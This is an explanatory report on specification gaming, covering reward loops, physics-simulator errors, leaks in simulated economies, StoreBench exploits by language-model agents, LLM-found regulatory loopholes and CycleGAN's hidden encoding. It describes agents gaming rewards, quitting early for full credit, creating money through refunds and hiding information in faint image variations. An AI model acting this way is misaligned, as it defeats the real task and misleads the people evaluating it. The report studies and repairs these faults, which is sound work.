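The carbon structures that William Punch evolved with a group of physicists are closer to a case of a missing cost. Structures with lower energy scored better. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point, which gave very low energy in the physicists' model, although real atoms strongly resist being pushed together. Adding a missing cost can stop one exploit but leave others. When the physicists changed the model to prevent the overlap, evolution found structures that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

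### How much energy current engines gain or lose

Researchers have measured these errors in several of the engines and environments used to train agents. The most precise figures are for Acrobot, a standard task in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) measures how far the pendulum's energy drifts when it should stay constant. The first row gives the step in the version distributed by Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments.

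| Time step (seconds) | Relative energy drift |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.355% |
| 0.05 | 0.000419% |
| 0.01 | 0.00000152% |

Acrobot uses a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, so the error falls steeply as the step gets shorter. Dividing the step by four reduced the energy drift by a factor of about 850. With the step size in the distributed version, the drift was large enough that a test based on energy could miss a 30% error in a link's mass or length. But an agent could probably gain little from a drift of a third of a percent, since its motor can supply far more energy.

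The integration method is a weaker guide to energy error for robots with many joints. SimBenchmark, a comparison by the developers of the engine RaiSim, tested five engines on a simulated four-legged robot. Although all five offer semi-implicit Euler, they differed considerably in how well they conserved energy for a given speed of computation. MuJoCo came first using a Runge-Kutta method, which it also offers, and DART came last. Energy error that stays bounded for the spring won't necessarily stay bounded for a robot whose joints and contacts need further corrections.

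An engine can also conserve one quantity well and another badly. In the same comparison, the Open Dynamics Engine ranked first for momentum but near the bottom for energy. A designer who checks only one of them could miss errors in the other.

Physics engines can be built to conserve momentum and energy more closely. *Dojo* (2022), which presents an engine of the same name, tested it on a simulated astronaut floating in space. After a second of random movements, Dojo had conserved momentum to the limit of the computer's precision. Over the next 100 seconds, its energy error stayed within a small band, which narrowed with shorter time steps. MuJoCo drifted in every scenario tested. Dojo's developers ran this comparison themselves, but one would expect this result from a method designed to preserve these quantities.

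Physics engines can lose energy too. Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015) and noted that those made for games often gave up accuracy for stability. Some added artificial damping, and Havok and PhysX ignored Coriolis forces, which affect bodies that move and rotate at once. Damping is an undeclared energy sink that makes a simulation less faithful, but it also makes energy created by errors harder to exploit, for the same reason that drag hid the Euler error from Sims.

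Simulations written by language models may need particular care. *PhysCodeBench* (2026) checked such programs on up to 102 mechanics problems, with a tolerance of 5%. Programs by Claude 3.5 passed the energy check for elastic collisions in 29% of the relevant cases and the momentum check in 38%. A system in which several AI agents corrected the code raised these rates to 76% and 84%. Claude 3.5 was already an old model by then, and newer ones probably do better. The pass rates don't distinguish programs that created energy from those that lost it, and only the former could lead to an exploit.

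Recent work provides less evidence of agents learning to exploit such errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit overlapping bodies, false impulses or contacts that stick when they should slide. The time step, collision shapes and engine settings determine which of these errors a policy can find. But neither the Acrobot measurements nor the 2026 robot audit showed a trained agent doing this. For Acrobot, a likely reason is that the drift is small. The PhysX error is a more serious risk because an agent rewarded for throwing objects far or fast could greatly increase its reward by learning to trigger it.

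## Rewards that can be collected again and again

A simulated world can conserve energy perfectly and still give out unlimited reward, because reward isn't drawn from a finite supply. The program can issue any amount of it whenever some condition holds. An agent's total reward is limited only by what it must use up to meet the condition again, such as a life or a target that stays down once hit. If it uses up nothing but time, it can keep collecting the same reward.

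### Bonuses for moving the right way

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal is far off, a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then takes it back again, so the agent earned reward on half of each lap and lost none on the other half.

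According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the bicycle circled the goal. But *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a passage from the paper that says the bicycle circled the starting point. This makes more sense, because a bicycle circling the goal at a constant distance would make no progress towards it and so would earn no reward.

The same list describes a soccer robot, which it traces to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The robot got a reward for touching the ball, so it learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible. There was no penalty for moving slightly away, which made another touch possible.

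Both rewards are examples of reward shaping, in which designers add bonuses for steps that should lead to the real goal. In a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to four places in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between places subtracts 1 point, and the move into the goal adds 100. Riding straight to the goal from the far end takes three moves between places and then the move into the goal, for a total of 97 points.

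If we now add a bonus of 3 points for every ordinary move towards the goal, each such move earns 2 points overall. A move back still loses 1 point, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

Whether an agent prefers the loop to the goal depends on how much it values later rewards. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that is $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. For a bicycle next to the goal, turning back and looping forever is worth

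$$\frac{2\gamma - 1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The loop is worth about 49 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent takes the 100 points instead. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loop is worth about 499, and the agent never finishes. A designer who tests the environment with a low discount factor can therefore miss a loop that an agent with a higher one would exploit.

### Potential functions

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add such bonuses safely. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

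$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent returns to where it started, the sum is $(\gamma^T-1)\Phi(s_0)$. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), this is exactly zero.

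For the bicycle, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places, and 9 for the goal. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did with no bonus. The direct ride earns 106 points, 9 more than with no bonus. Every other route from the same start to the goal also gains 9.

With discounting, a loop can yield positive reward if the potential is negative. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. An agent that stands still at a distance of 10 receives $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ points per step. Even if it stands there forever, its discounted total is 10 points, the same amount that an agent walking to the goal collects from the potential. In a ledger of raw rewards, the gain from standing still would be unbounded, although the agent has no reason to stay. To check a shaping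 reward, the designer has to discount the entries as the agent does.

The full proof also covers worlds with chance events. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $R$ is the original reward for the step. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and both adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

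$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + F + \gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\right)\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the world with the extra reward, so the best achievable value there is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the same actions are still best. A similar identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

For $\gamma = 1$, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more reward is available. The row of four places breaks this assumption, since the bicycle could go back and forth forever. The bonuses still cancel on every round trip, as the sum above shows.

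Ng and his coauthors also proved that a shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some world with the same states and actions. It may still be harmless in a particular world, but the designer has to check that world's rules to know (the section on proofs gives a general method).

The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which for the four places is 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 for the goal. Every correct move then earns 0 and every move back earns −2, so the agent finds out about a mistake immediately. Designers rarely know these values, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen uses minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

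### Flawed rewards and changing potentials

The theorem guarantees only that shaping won't change which policy is best under the original reward. If the best policy already follows a loop, it will still be the best one after shaping.

OpenAI reported the best-known reward loop in 2016. Its researchers trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

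Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that isn't based on a potential. On that reading, the theorem explains what went wrong. But Dharna and colleagues describe the score as the whole reward, as is usual for such games. In that case circling would be the best policy, and by the theorem, adding even a well-designed potential for progress along the course would not change that. The theorem is useful only once the designer has decided which part of the reward expresses the real goal.

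A potential that changes during training can also create a loop. Suppose a program sets each place's potential by estimating how promising the place is, and keeps revising its estimates. The bicycle moves from a place with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and receives 3 points. The program then lowers the second place's potential to 0, so the bicycle can leave without losing points. If the estimate later rises to 3 again, the bicycle can return for another 3 points.

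The error occurs because the program lowered its estimate of the place's potential without deducting the decrease from the reward. To avoid this, the program can save the potential it used when the agent arrived and subtract that same number at the next step, even if the estimate has changed since. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential at step $t$, the extra reward becomes $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$, and the intermediate terms cancel again.

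### Targets that come back

Each target the boat hit disappeared for a while, then came back without using any of the boat's resources, as grass regrows in the meadow. The delay limited how fast the boat could earn points but not how many it could earn in total.

Whether circling beats racing depends on how long each circle takes and how long the game lasts. If a course had 60 targets of equal value, a boat that hit three of them every 5 seconds would score as much in 100 seconds as it would by hitting every target once. If the three targets were so far apart that each circle took 30 seconds, the boat would need 600 seconds. Dharna and colleagues think that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or the course had no lagoon. But moving the targets apart would only slow the circling, so it could still score more than racing in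 a longer game.

Their 2026 collection includes a similar case from *StarCraft II*, in a new account by Mikayel Samvelyan of experiments from 2019. He and his colleagues rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time. Instead of killing these units, the agents let the shields recover and then shot at them again.

If such a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it immediately earns 150 points. Letting the shields recover fully ten times before killing it earns 650. This is the same problem as in the bicycle example, because the agents gained reward for damage but lost none when the enemy recovered. A potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining health and shields would keep the undiscounted total at 150, however long the fight lasted.

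Other loops depend on a steady supply of enemies. In a 2021 competition for agents playing the dungeon game *NetHack*, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters rather than pursuing the game's goal. *Specification Gaming Examples* also lists an agent that stayed on the first floor in *Elevator Action* and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward each time.

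### Two Q*bert loops

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player jumps between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play the game with a simple evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, they tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network and combined the 50 best. They let each game continue after the agent lost a life so the agent could learn strategies that span several lives.

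One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this.

Dying did have a cost here. The trouble was that the reward for the kill covered it. If a kill earns $v$ points and the game grants a life for every $L$ points, each round changes the number of lives by

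$$\frac{v}{L}-1$$

on average. The loop can continue indefinitely if $v$ is at least $L$. If an extra life required twice as many points as a kill earns, an agent with four spare lives would use them up in about eight rounds. The designer could therefore end the loop by changing this exchange rate, without removing the reward for killing enemies. Ending each training game at the first death would also have hidden the loop, but the game's rules would still have allowed it.

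Another agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game didn't move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before it reached the time limit of 25,000 steps.

The agent couldn't do this reliably. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how long the agent waited at the start. Its average was still 263,242 points, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. An average can therefore make a rare, enormous gain look like a general improvement. As with the suffocating creatures in *Species*, it is unclear whether the bug involved a missing resource cost.

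### Three ways to stop a loop

A designer can make a reward run out, penalize the agent for undoing its progress, or reward only the final outcome. The table shows the effect of each option in the bicycle example with four places, without discounting. A round trip starts at the far end and consists of one move forward and one move back.

| Reward rule | Straight to the goal | Ten round trips, then the goal | 500 round trips, never the goal |
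|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every move forward | 106 | 116 | 500 |
| Bonus only on the first visit to each place | 106 | 86 | −997 |
| Bonus taken back on every move back | 106 | 86 | −1,000 |
| No bonus | 97 | 77 | −1,000 |

All three repairs make the direct ride best, but they can have different effects elsewhere. Suppose there is a dead end one move off the route, with a bonus of 3 points for the first visit. An agent loses 2 points going in and out, so the best agent makes the detour and gains 1 point overall. If it also lost the 3-point bonus on leaving, it would have no reason to go in.

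Bonuses that run out limit the distraction, but they don't always preserve the best policy. The theorem's guarantee applies only if every way of finishing ends with the same potential, and an agent that has collected more bonuses ends with a higher one. Klassen avoids this problem in an example where an agent has to pick up four flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. The agent can't pick up a flag twice, and every successful run collects all four, so the bonuses don't favour one successful route over another.

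Making rewards run out also requires a rule for when two things count as the same. A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for each new screen. The program stored the screens and didn't reward close matches. The agent left the first room as intended, but then stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking around. Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection, citing Whidden's 2024 account.

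The agent could collect each reward there only once, but there were a huge number of slightly different screens. Five people who can each stand on any of 20 squares can be arranged in up to 3.2 million ways. Whidden increased how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. This passes the repair test only loosely, since it made an existing rule stricter instead of adding a cost.

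A penalty for undoing progress works best when the program can measure progress well. The penalty also has to equal the bonus for making that progress. If it is smaller, the agent still gains some reward each time it repeats the loop, and if it is larger, the agent may avoid stepping back even when it needs to, for example to get around an obstacle.

Rewarding only the final outcome removes the intermediate bonuses, but the agent may then never receive any reward to learn from. To win *NetHack*, an agent must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that a reward only for winning gives them no usable signal, so designers use the game's score despite the loops it allows.

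An agent can collect even a reward for an outcome without achieving that outcome. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play *Minecraft* and rewarded it for obtaining certain items, which players normally craft from materials. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the game had put the materials in place. This added the item to its inventory without using up any materials. The agent couldn't use the item to make anything else, but the reward function counted it.

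This is a case of a missing cost. The game didn't register the trick as a crafting event, so rewarding crafting events instead would probably have stopped it. The trick didn't appear when the researchers started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games. They thought this was because the model was better at basic crafting and could therefore reach later rewards that required real tools. An agent that can earn more by doing the task properly has less incentive to use the exploit, but the reward function still contains the error.

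### Repeated rewards that designers want

Many tasks are meant to give reward repeatedly. An agent that balances a pole should get credit for every second the pole stays upright, even though the pole keeps returning to nearly the same position. Pinball players are meant to hit the same switches many times. They may also nudge the table a little, but the machine penalises too much nudging with a "tilt". One agent on the public list nudged the table gently enough to avoid a tilt while rolling the ball back and forth over a high-scoring switch forever. Repeated points and nudging are both part of pinball, but a designer who wanted an agent to learn to use the flippers would still call this an exploit.

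Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether a reward loop is a problem also depends on the purpose of the experiment. If researchers want to know how well an algorithm can maximise a given score, a loop that achieves a high score is a success. It is a problem if they want the agent to do the task that the score was supposed to represent.

The designer can make this judgement less arbitrary by writing down, before training, what each further reward should correspond to in the task. Tracking a measure of success separate from the reward also helps. If ten times as many laps earn ten times as much reward but leave that measure unchanged, the loop is very probably an exploit. For the boat, the measure could be how far it gets along the course, which wouldn't improve however long it circled. For the pole, it could be the time spent upright, which would grow along with the reward.

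This test doesn't require knowing what the game's original programmers intended. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, an agent learned to make a key reappear. The list describes this as a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game, but notes that it may be an intentional feature. Someone training an agent to reach the later rooms can check whether the extra keys help it get there without settling that question.

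## Money and goods created from nothing in simulated economies

Unlike reward, money and goods can pass from one agent to another, so a faulty rule that creates them from nothing also affects agents that never use it. *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007), an overview of how physicists model money, warns that agents who could manufacture money would buy all goods for nothing. Ordinary agents in such models can only receive money from others or pay it to them, while a central bank or government can add to the total.

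A leak is an increase in money or goods that the designer didn't declare, so new money isn't always a leak. In one of the worlds in *The AI Economist* (2021), for example, agents earn coins by building houses from stone and wood, which is a declared source of new money.

### How an economy leaks

If a program transfers a sword between two players by adding it to the receiver's inventory before removing it from the giver's, a connection failure between the two steps leaves both players with a sword. To prevent this, the program has to complete both steps or neither. The *Minecraft* agent that closed its inventory before the game had placed the materials used a similar gap in timing.

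Goods can also multiply through conversions that each look reasonable. Say that one log makes four planks, a merchant gives one tool for three planks, and another merchant gives one log for a tool. An agent with 3 logs makes 12 planks, trades them for 4 tools and ends up with 4 logs. After ten rounds it has 50. Each round multiplies the logs by about

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

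A fee of a quarter of the logs per round would end the growth. A flat fee of 2 logs would stop only agents with 6 logs or fewer, since the gain grows with the stock but the fee doesn't. (The section on proofs shows how to rule out such loops from the exchange rates.)

Rounding can let an agent repeatedly profit from trading the same goods, even if buying and selling prices are the same. If apples cost 0.6 coins each and a shop rounds every payment to the nearest coin, an agent can buy ten apples together for 6 coins and sell them one at a time for a total of 10.

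Negative numbers can also create money. A program that subtracts price times quantity from the buyer's cash will pay 10 coins to an agent that orders −5 apples at 2 coins each. Rejecting negative orders fixes this, but debt is harder to handle. If an agent with no coins pays 10 to another agent with none, their balances of −10 and +10 still add up to zero. If the program then deletes the debtor, the other agent keeps its 10 coins and the total rises to 10.

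*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which language models run online stores, lets the bank balance go negative but ends the simulation after 10 consecutive days below zero. If overdrafts carry no interest, an agent can borrow for free by staying overdrawn for nine days, repaying on the tenth and starting again.

Wealth can also appear when a program values goods at more than the agent paid for them. If an agent buys a shirt for 10 dollars and the program values it at its retail price of 25, the agent's recorded wealth rises by 15 dollars before it sells the shirt. The choice of valuation rule matters in environments such as *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee supply chain that scores a firm by its net income and revalues accounts at the end of each period.

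### Learning systems built as markets

Some researchers have used markets as a learning method. In the 1980s, John Holland designed a system of simple rules that bid for the right to act and pay the rules that acted before them. Useful rules were meant to become rich and useless ones to go bankrupt. But Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, point out that Holland's system didn't conserve money, which could cause inflation. They say the first design to conserve money, apart from consumption and outside reward, was one that Schmidhuber published in 1987.

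*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) tests an economy in which programs cannot create money from nothing. In its system, Hayek, small programs compete in a series of auctions. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts on the world, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. No program can bid more than it has, and each new program gets its starting money from its parent. With these rules, Hayek learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8 blocks.

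When Baum and Durdanovic broke the conservation of money in various ways, the programs learned to exploit any way of creating money instead of solving the hard problems. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers broke conservation deliberately. The economy also collapsed, to essentially random programs, if money drained out too fast.

However, conservation alone wasn't enough. In another experiment, Baum and Durdanovic picked each auction's winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win. The altered system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

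*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived this design with language-model agents. An agent's bid is fixed and can exceed its wealth, so an agent with 2 units could bid 10, pay the previous actor and fall to −8. Deleting it then would leave the previous actor with 8 units created from nothing. The training procedure avoids this by deleting the bankrupt agent, restoring the others' wealth to what it was before the task and running the task again.

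New agents could still be a source of free money. They can start with some wealth, and the published algorithm, unlike Hayek, doesn't deduct it from a parent. A new agent also outbids all its competitors the first time it can act, and pays that bid to whichever agent acted before it. An established agent could therefore live partly on newcomers' starting money, much as Polyworld's cannibals lived on their children. Qi and colleagues didn't report any agents that did this. A periodic rent removes money from every agent, and the market raised the agents' accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 15.9% to 57.0%.

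### Free storage in a trading competition

Adding a missing cost doesn't always change what agents do. In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, software agents buy computer parts, assemble PCs and sell them. In 2003, many agents ordered huge quantities of parts on the first day, before they had any information about demand. The organisers wanted agents to manage their stock throughout the game, so in 2004 they introduced storage costs and changed supplier prices and the customer market. First-day orders stayed high in the qualifying round, and the organisers raised storage costs fivefold. In games where no agent blocked the others' orders, first-day orders still ended up 14% higher than in 2003.

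In *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman studied whether any storage cost would have worked. Over six months, they ran 2,670 games with versions of their own agent that bought different amounts on the first day, and looked for combinations of these versions in which no agent could gain much by switching to another.

Higher storage costs reduced early buying, but not enough. The target was a total below 2, on a scale where 3 means that first-day orders take up about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. Even with storage costs of 320% a year, the estimated total was 2.7 to 3.3, and the agents almost always lost money. The behaviour therefore fails the repair test. Free storage had made early buying cheaper, but agents also had reason to buy early because suppliers had the most capacity and the lowest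 prices on the first day.

### StoreBench's catalogue of exploits

The most detailed recent record of leaks in an economic environment comes from Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*. A language-model agent runs a fictional online clothing store for 30 to 365 simulated days, using real commerce software. It sets prices, orders stock, ships orders and handles returns. Its score is

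$$R = 0.7 \times \text{business} + 0.2 \times \text{reliability} + 0.1 \times \text{continuity}.$$

The business score is the growth of the store's net assets, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Unsold stock counts only at its salvage value, so an agent can't increase its score by buying shirts and valuing them at the retail price. The reliability score is the average of the on-time shipping rate and the share of returns handled. The continuity score is the share of the task's time windows (usually 12 hours each) that the agent attends.

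Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 trials run before they hardened the environment, and searched the code for exploits. They found seven exploits and two errors that hurt honest agents. The last column of the table gives each exploit's category under this report's definitions.

| Exploit | Measured before the repair | Repair | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit early and keep full continuity credit | 97% of trials got full credit, including 16 that quit | Divide by all windows in the task | Scoring |
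| Let the platform ship late orders, which didn't count against the on-time rate | No count given | Count them as failures | Scoring |
| End the episode with orders still open | 478 trials escaped at least five obligations each | Enforce every obligation that was due | Missing cost |
| Republish a delisted product without the listing fee | 201 times in 38 trials | Charge the fee and apply the listing limit | Missing cost |
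| Advertise cheap sizes that are out of stock | No count given | Use only the prices of sizes in stock | Measurement of demand |
| Refund 80% and get full credit for the return | 80% was the most profitable refund | Give credit in proportion to the refund | Scoring |
| Refund a sale before its payment has settled | No count given | Reduce the pending payment | Missing cost |

Ending an episode used to cancel every open order without a fine. This is a missing cost because the store's rules already fined unshipped orders, and the agent escaped those fines only because the simulation stopped. An agent could gain from this only once per episode, but the gain grew with the number of orders left open. The repair adds a final settlement that charges for everything due by the end of the episode. The cancellations were also missing from the reliability score, so the exploit included a scoring fault.

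The continuity exploit involved no resource. The program divided the number of windows attended by the number played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 windows scored 1 instead of 0.083. This added about 0.09 points to the total score. Charging a fee for quitting might have discouraged this, but an agent that quit would still have been scored as having full attendance.

The figures in the table show how often the faulty rules benefited an agent, whether or not it set out to exploit them. Most of the trials with full continuity credit had not ended early. Likewise, the 478 trials would include any in which an agent simply fell behind on its orders.

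The refund exploit that Raghuvanshi and colleagues call "phantom cash" comes closest to a loop that creates money at no cost. Refunding a sale before its payment had settled gave the store spendable money backed by a payment that would never arrive. The agent could repeat this for as long as it had unsettled sales. The fix subtracts the refund from the pending payment, and *E-Commerce Bench* similarly subtracts refunds from money not yet released to the store.

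An agent could publish a product without paying the listing fee because the program had two publishing tools and charged for only one. The repaired version charges the fee whichever tool the agent uses. Designers can avoid such gaps by putting the charge in the code that changes the product's status, instead of in each tool that can trigger the change.

The pricing exploit also gave the store real money, but it wasn't caused by a missing cost. Demand depended on the median price of all sizes, including those out of stock. If a shirt's only available size cost 60 dollars and an unavailable one was listed at 10, customers responded as if the shirt cost 35. The fix changed which prices the program used and added no cost for the agent.

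The repaired refund rule may still leave some incentive to underpay customers. Let $V$ be the total value of the returns in an episode and $s$ the amount of net-asset growth that raises the business score from 0 to 1. Refunding 80% of every return keeps $0.2V$ in the store, which adds $0.7 \times 0.2V/s$ to the total score. It also reduces the returns part of the reliability score by 20%, or 0.02 of the total. If customers accept the refunds and the business score is below its maximum, underpaying is therefore worthwhile when

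$$V > \frac{s}{7}.$$

Whether returns in StoreBench ever reach this level depends on the task.

A rounding error had made honest refunds even less attractive. Payments could include fractions of a cent, and the program rounded the default refund up. If a customer had paid 19.996 dollars, the payment provider would reject a refund of 20.00 because it exceeded the payment, but would accept 16.00. The other error that hurt honest agents left a return open whenever the refund was paid in instalments, even if the customer got everything back. This happened with 4,965 returns in 496 trials.

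### How well the repairs hold

Each StoreBench exploit has its own regression test, a small program that retries the exploit after every code change. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also wrote a scripted policy, the exploiter, that uses every exploit in the catalogue. They run it whenever they recalibrate the scores, and the calibration fails if the exploiter beats an honest policy. After the repairs, the exploiter averaged 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for scripted policies that traded honestly and 0.10 for a policy that attended every window and did nothing.

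The exploiter's low score shows that the old exploits together are no longer a good strategy, but a competent store manager might still gain by adding one of them, such as the 80% refund. The individual tests can check this better, provided they measure the effect on the score and not only whether the code behaves as specified.

The researchers looked for new exploits by running 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing (keeping small changes that raise the score) on one task. The best scores were 0.21 and 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72. They also trained a language model on 1,080 episodes in the repaired environment. Its average score on other tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, mainly because it shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. This is encouraging, but the trained model still passed only 3 of 99 test episodes, and a stronger model might find exploits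 it missed.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those systems into fictional worlds.

A language model reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan to get a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences from a written description and calculates the score. Training then makes high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule against it to the next prompt, so the model must find another way to score well. Each system gets 60 plans in total.

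In the historical systems, the trained model rediscovered on average 61.25% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 90.85% of its strategies matched one of those amendments. Without training, the same number of plans covered 53.75% of the loopholes. The model that scored the plans also did the matching, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. In the fictional systems, the trained model found fewer loopholes than untrained sampling did (52.10% compared with 60.60%).

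Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the historical systems by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. This makes sense if loopholes avoid the outcomes that the rules penalise, because the penalties then don't apply, whatever their size.

One historical system rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan included buying a ticket to a city further on and leaving at the stopover, which was the traveller's actual destination. If a direct ticket costs 300 dollars and the longer journey costs 200, the traveller saves 100. The prices are inconsistent, as in a conversion loop, but the traveller can't complete a loop because the unused flight can't be resold.

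Liu and colleagues use "accounting loophole" to mean a counting fault, in which people manipulate a countable measure instead of improving what it should represent. A school funded by its graduation rate might remove students with low scores, and an agency judged by its caseload might split one case into several. If the agency is paid per case, splitting does bring in more money, but the remedy is to count the original cases correctly rather than charge a fee for each case, which would also burden honest work.

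Two of their other types are closer to missing costs. In an "eligibility exploit", someone opens several accounts or registers shell companies to get the same benefit repeatedly, which works because new identities cost too little. In a "temporal exploit", the cost of an immediate gain falls after the evaluation period, much like the orders left open at the end of a StoreBench episode. But they used these labels to design the invented systems, while the 61.25% refers to the historical ones, so it doesn't show what share of the rediscovered loopholes involved a missing cost.

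## Information, memory and computing time that cost nothing

Copying information doesn't use it up. An agent that gives away 10 coins has 10 fewer, but if it tells another agent where the food is, both of them know. A designer therefore can't use a ledger to balance the total, as they can for energy or money. They can still check which agents can learn what, what resources an agent must spend to do so, and through which channel. A channel is any route by which a fact can reach an agent, such as a sensor, a file or an error message.

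Computing time and memory are more like ordinary resources than information is. A second of processor time one program uses isn't available to another, so an environment can meter it. But agents can often replace computing with information, because an agent with a copy of the answer doesn't need to work it out.

### How much an agent can know

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let $X$ be a hidden answer and $Y$ everything the agent is allowed to know. The uncertainty about $X$, called its entropy, is

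$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 3 bits for eight equally likely answers. If $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the agent knows $Y$, the mutual information is the reduction

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

A clue that rules out four of the eight answers leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit.

Suppose the agent works out its response $Z$ from $Y$ alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with $X$. The data-processing inequality states that

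$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

However clever the agent is, its response can't contain more information about the hidden answer than its permitted inputs did. To prove this, one can write the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $Z$ reveals nothing new about $X$ to someone who already knows $Y$. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

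Designers can compare an agent's accuracy with what its permitted inputs allow. If a yes-or-no answer has even odds, an agent that gets it right 90% of the time must have at least 0.53 bits of information about it. If the permitted inputs carry only 0.1 bits about the answer, the agent can be right at most about 68% of the time. An agent that reliably does better has another source of information, or the designer has underestimated what the permitted inputs reveal.

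The inequality also shows how to detect a hidden channel in CycleGAN, an image program in Dharna and colleagues' collection. CycleGAN learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs, and its training favoured reconstructions that matched the originals. One reconstruction showed the black dots on a white roof, although the map looked plain grey there. Unless the program had memorised that roof, the map must have contained information about the dots. CycleGAN had encoded this information in variations too faint for people to see.

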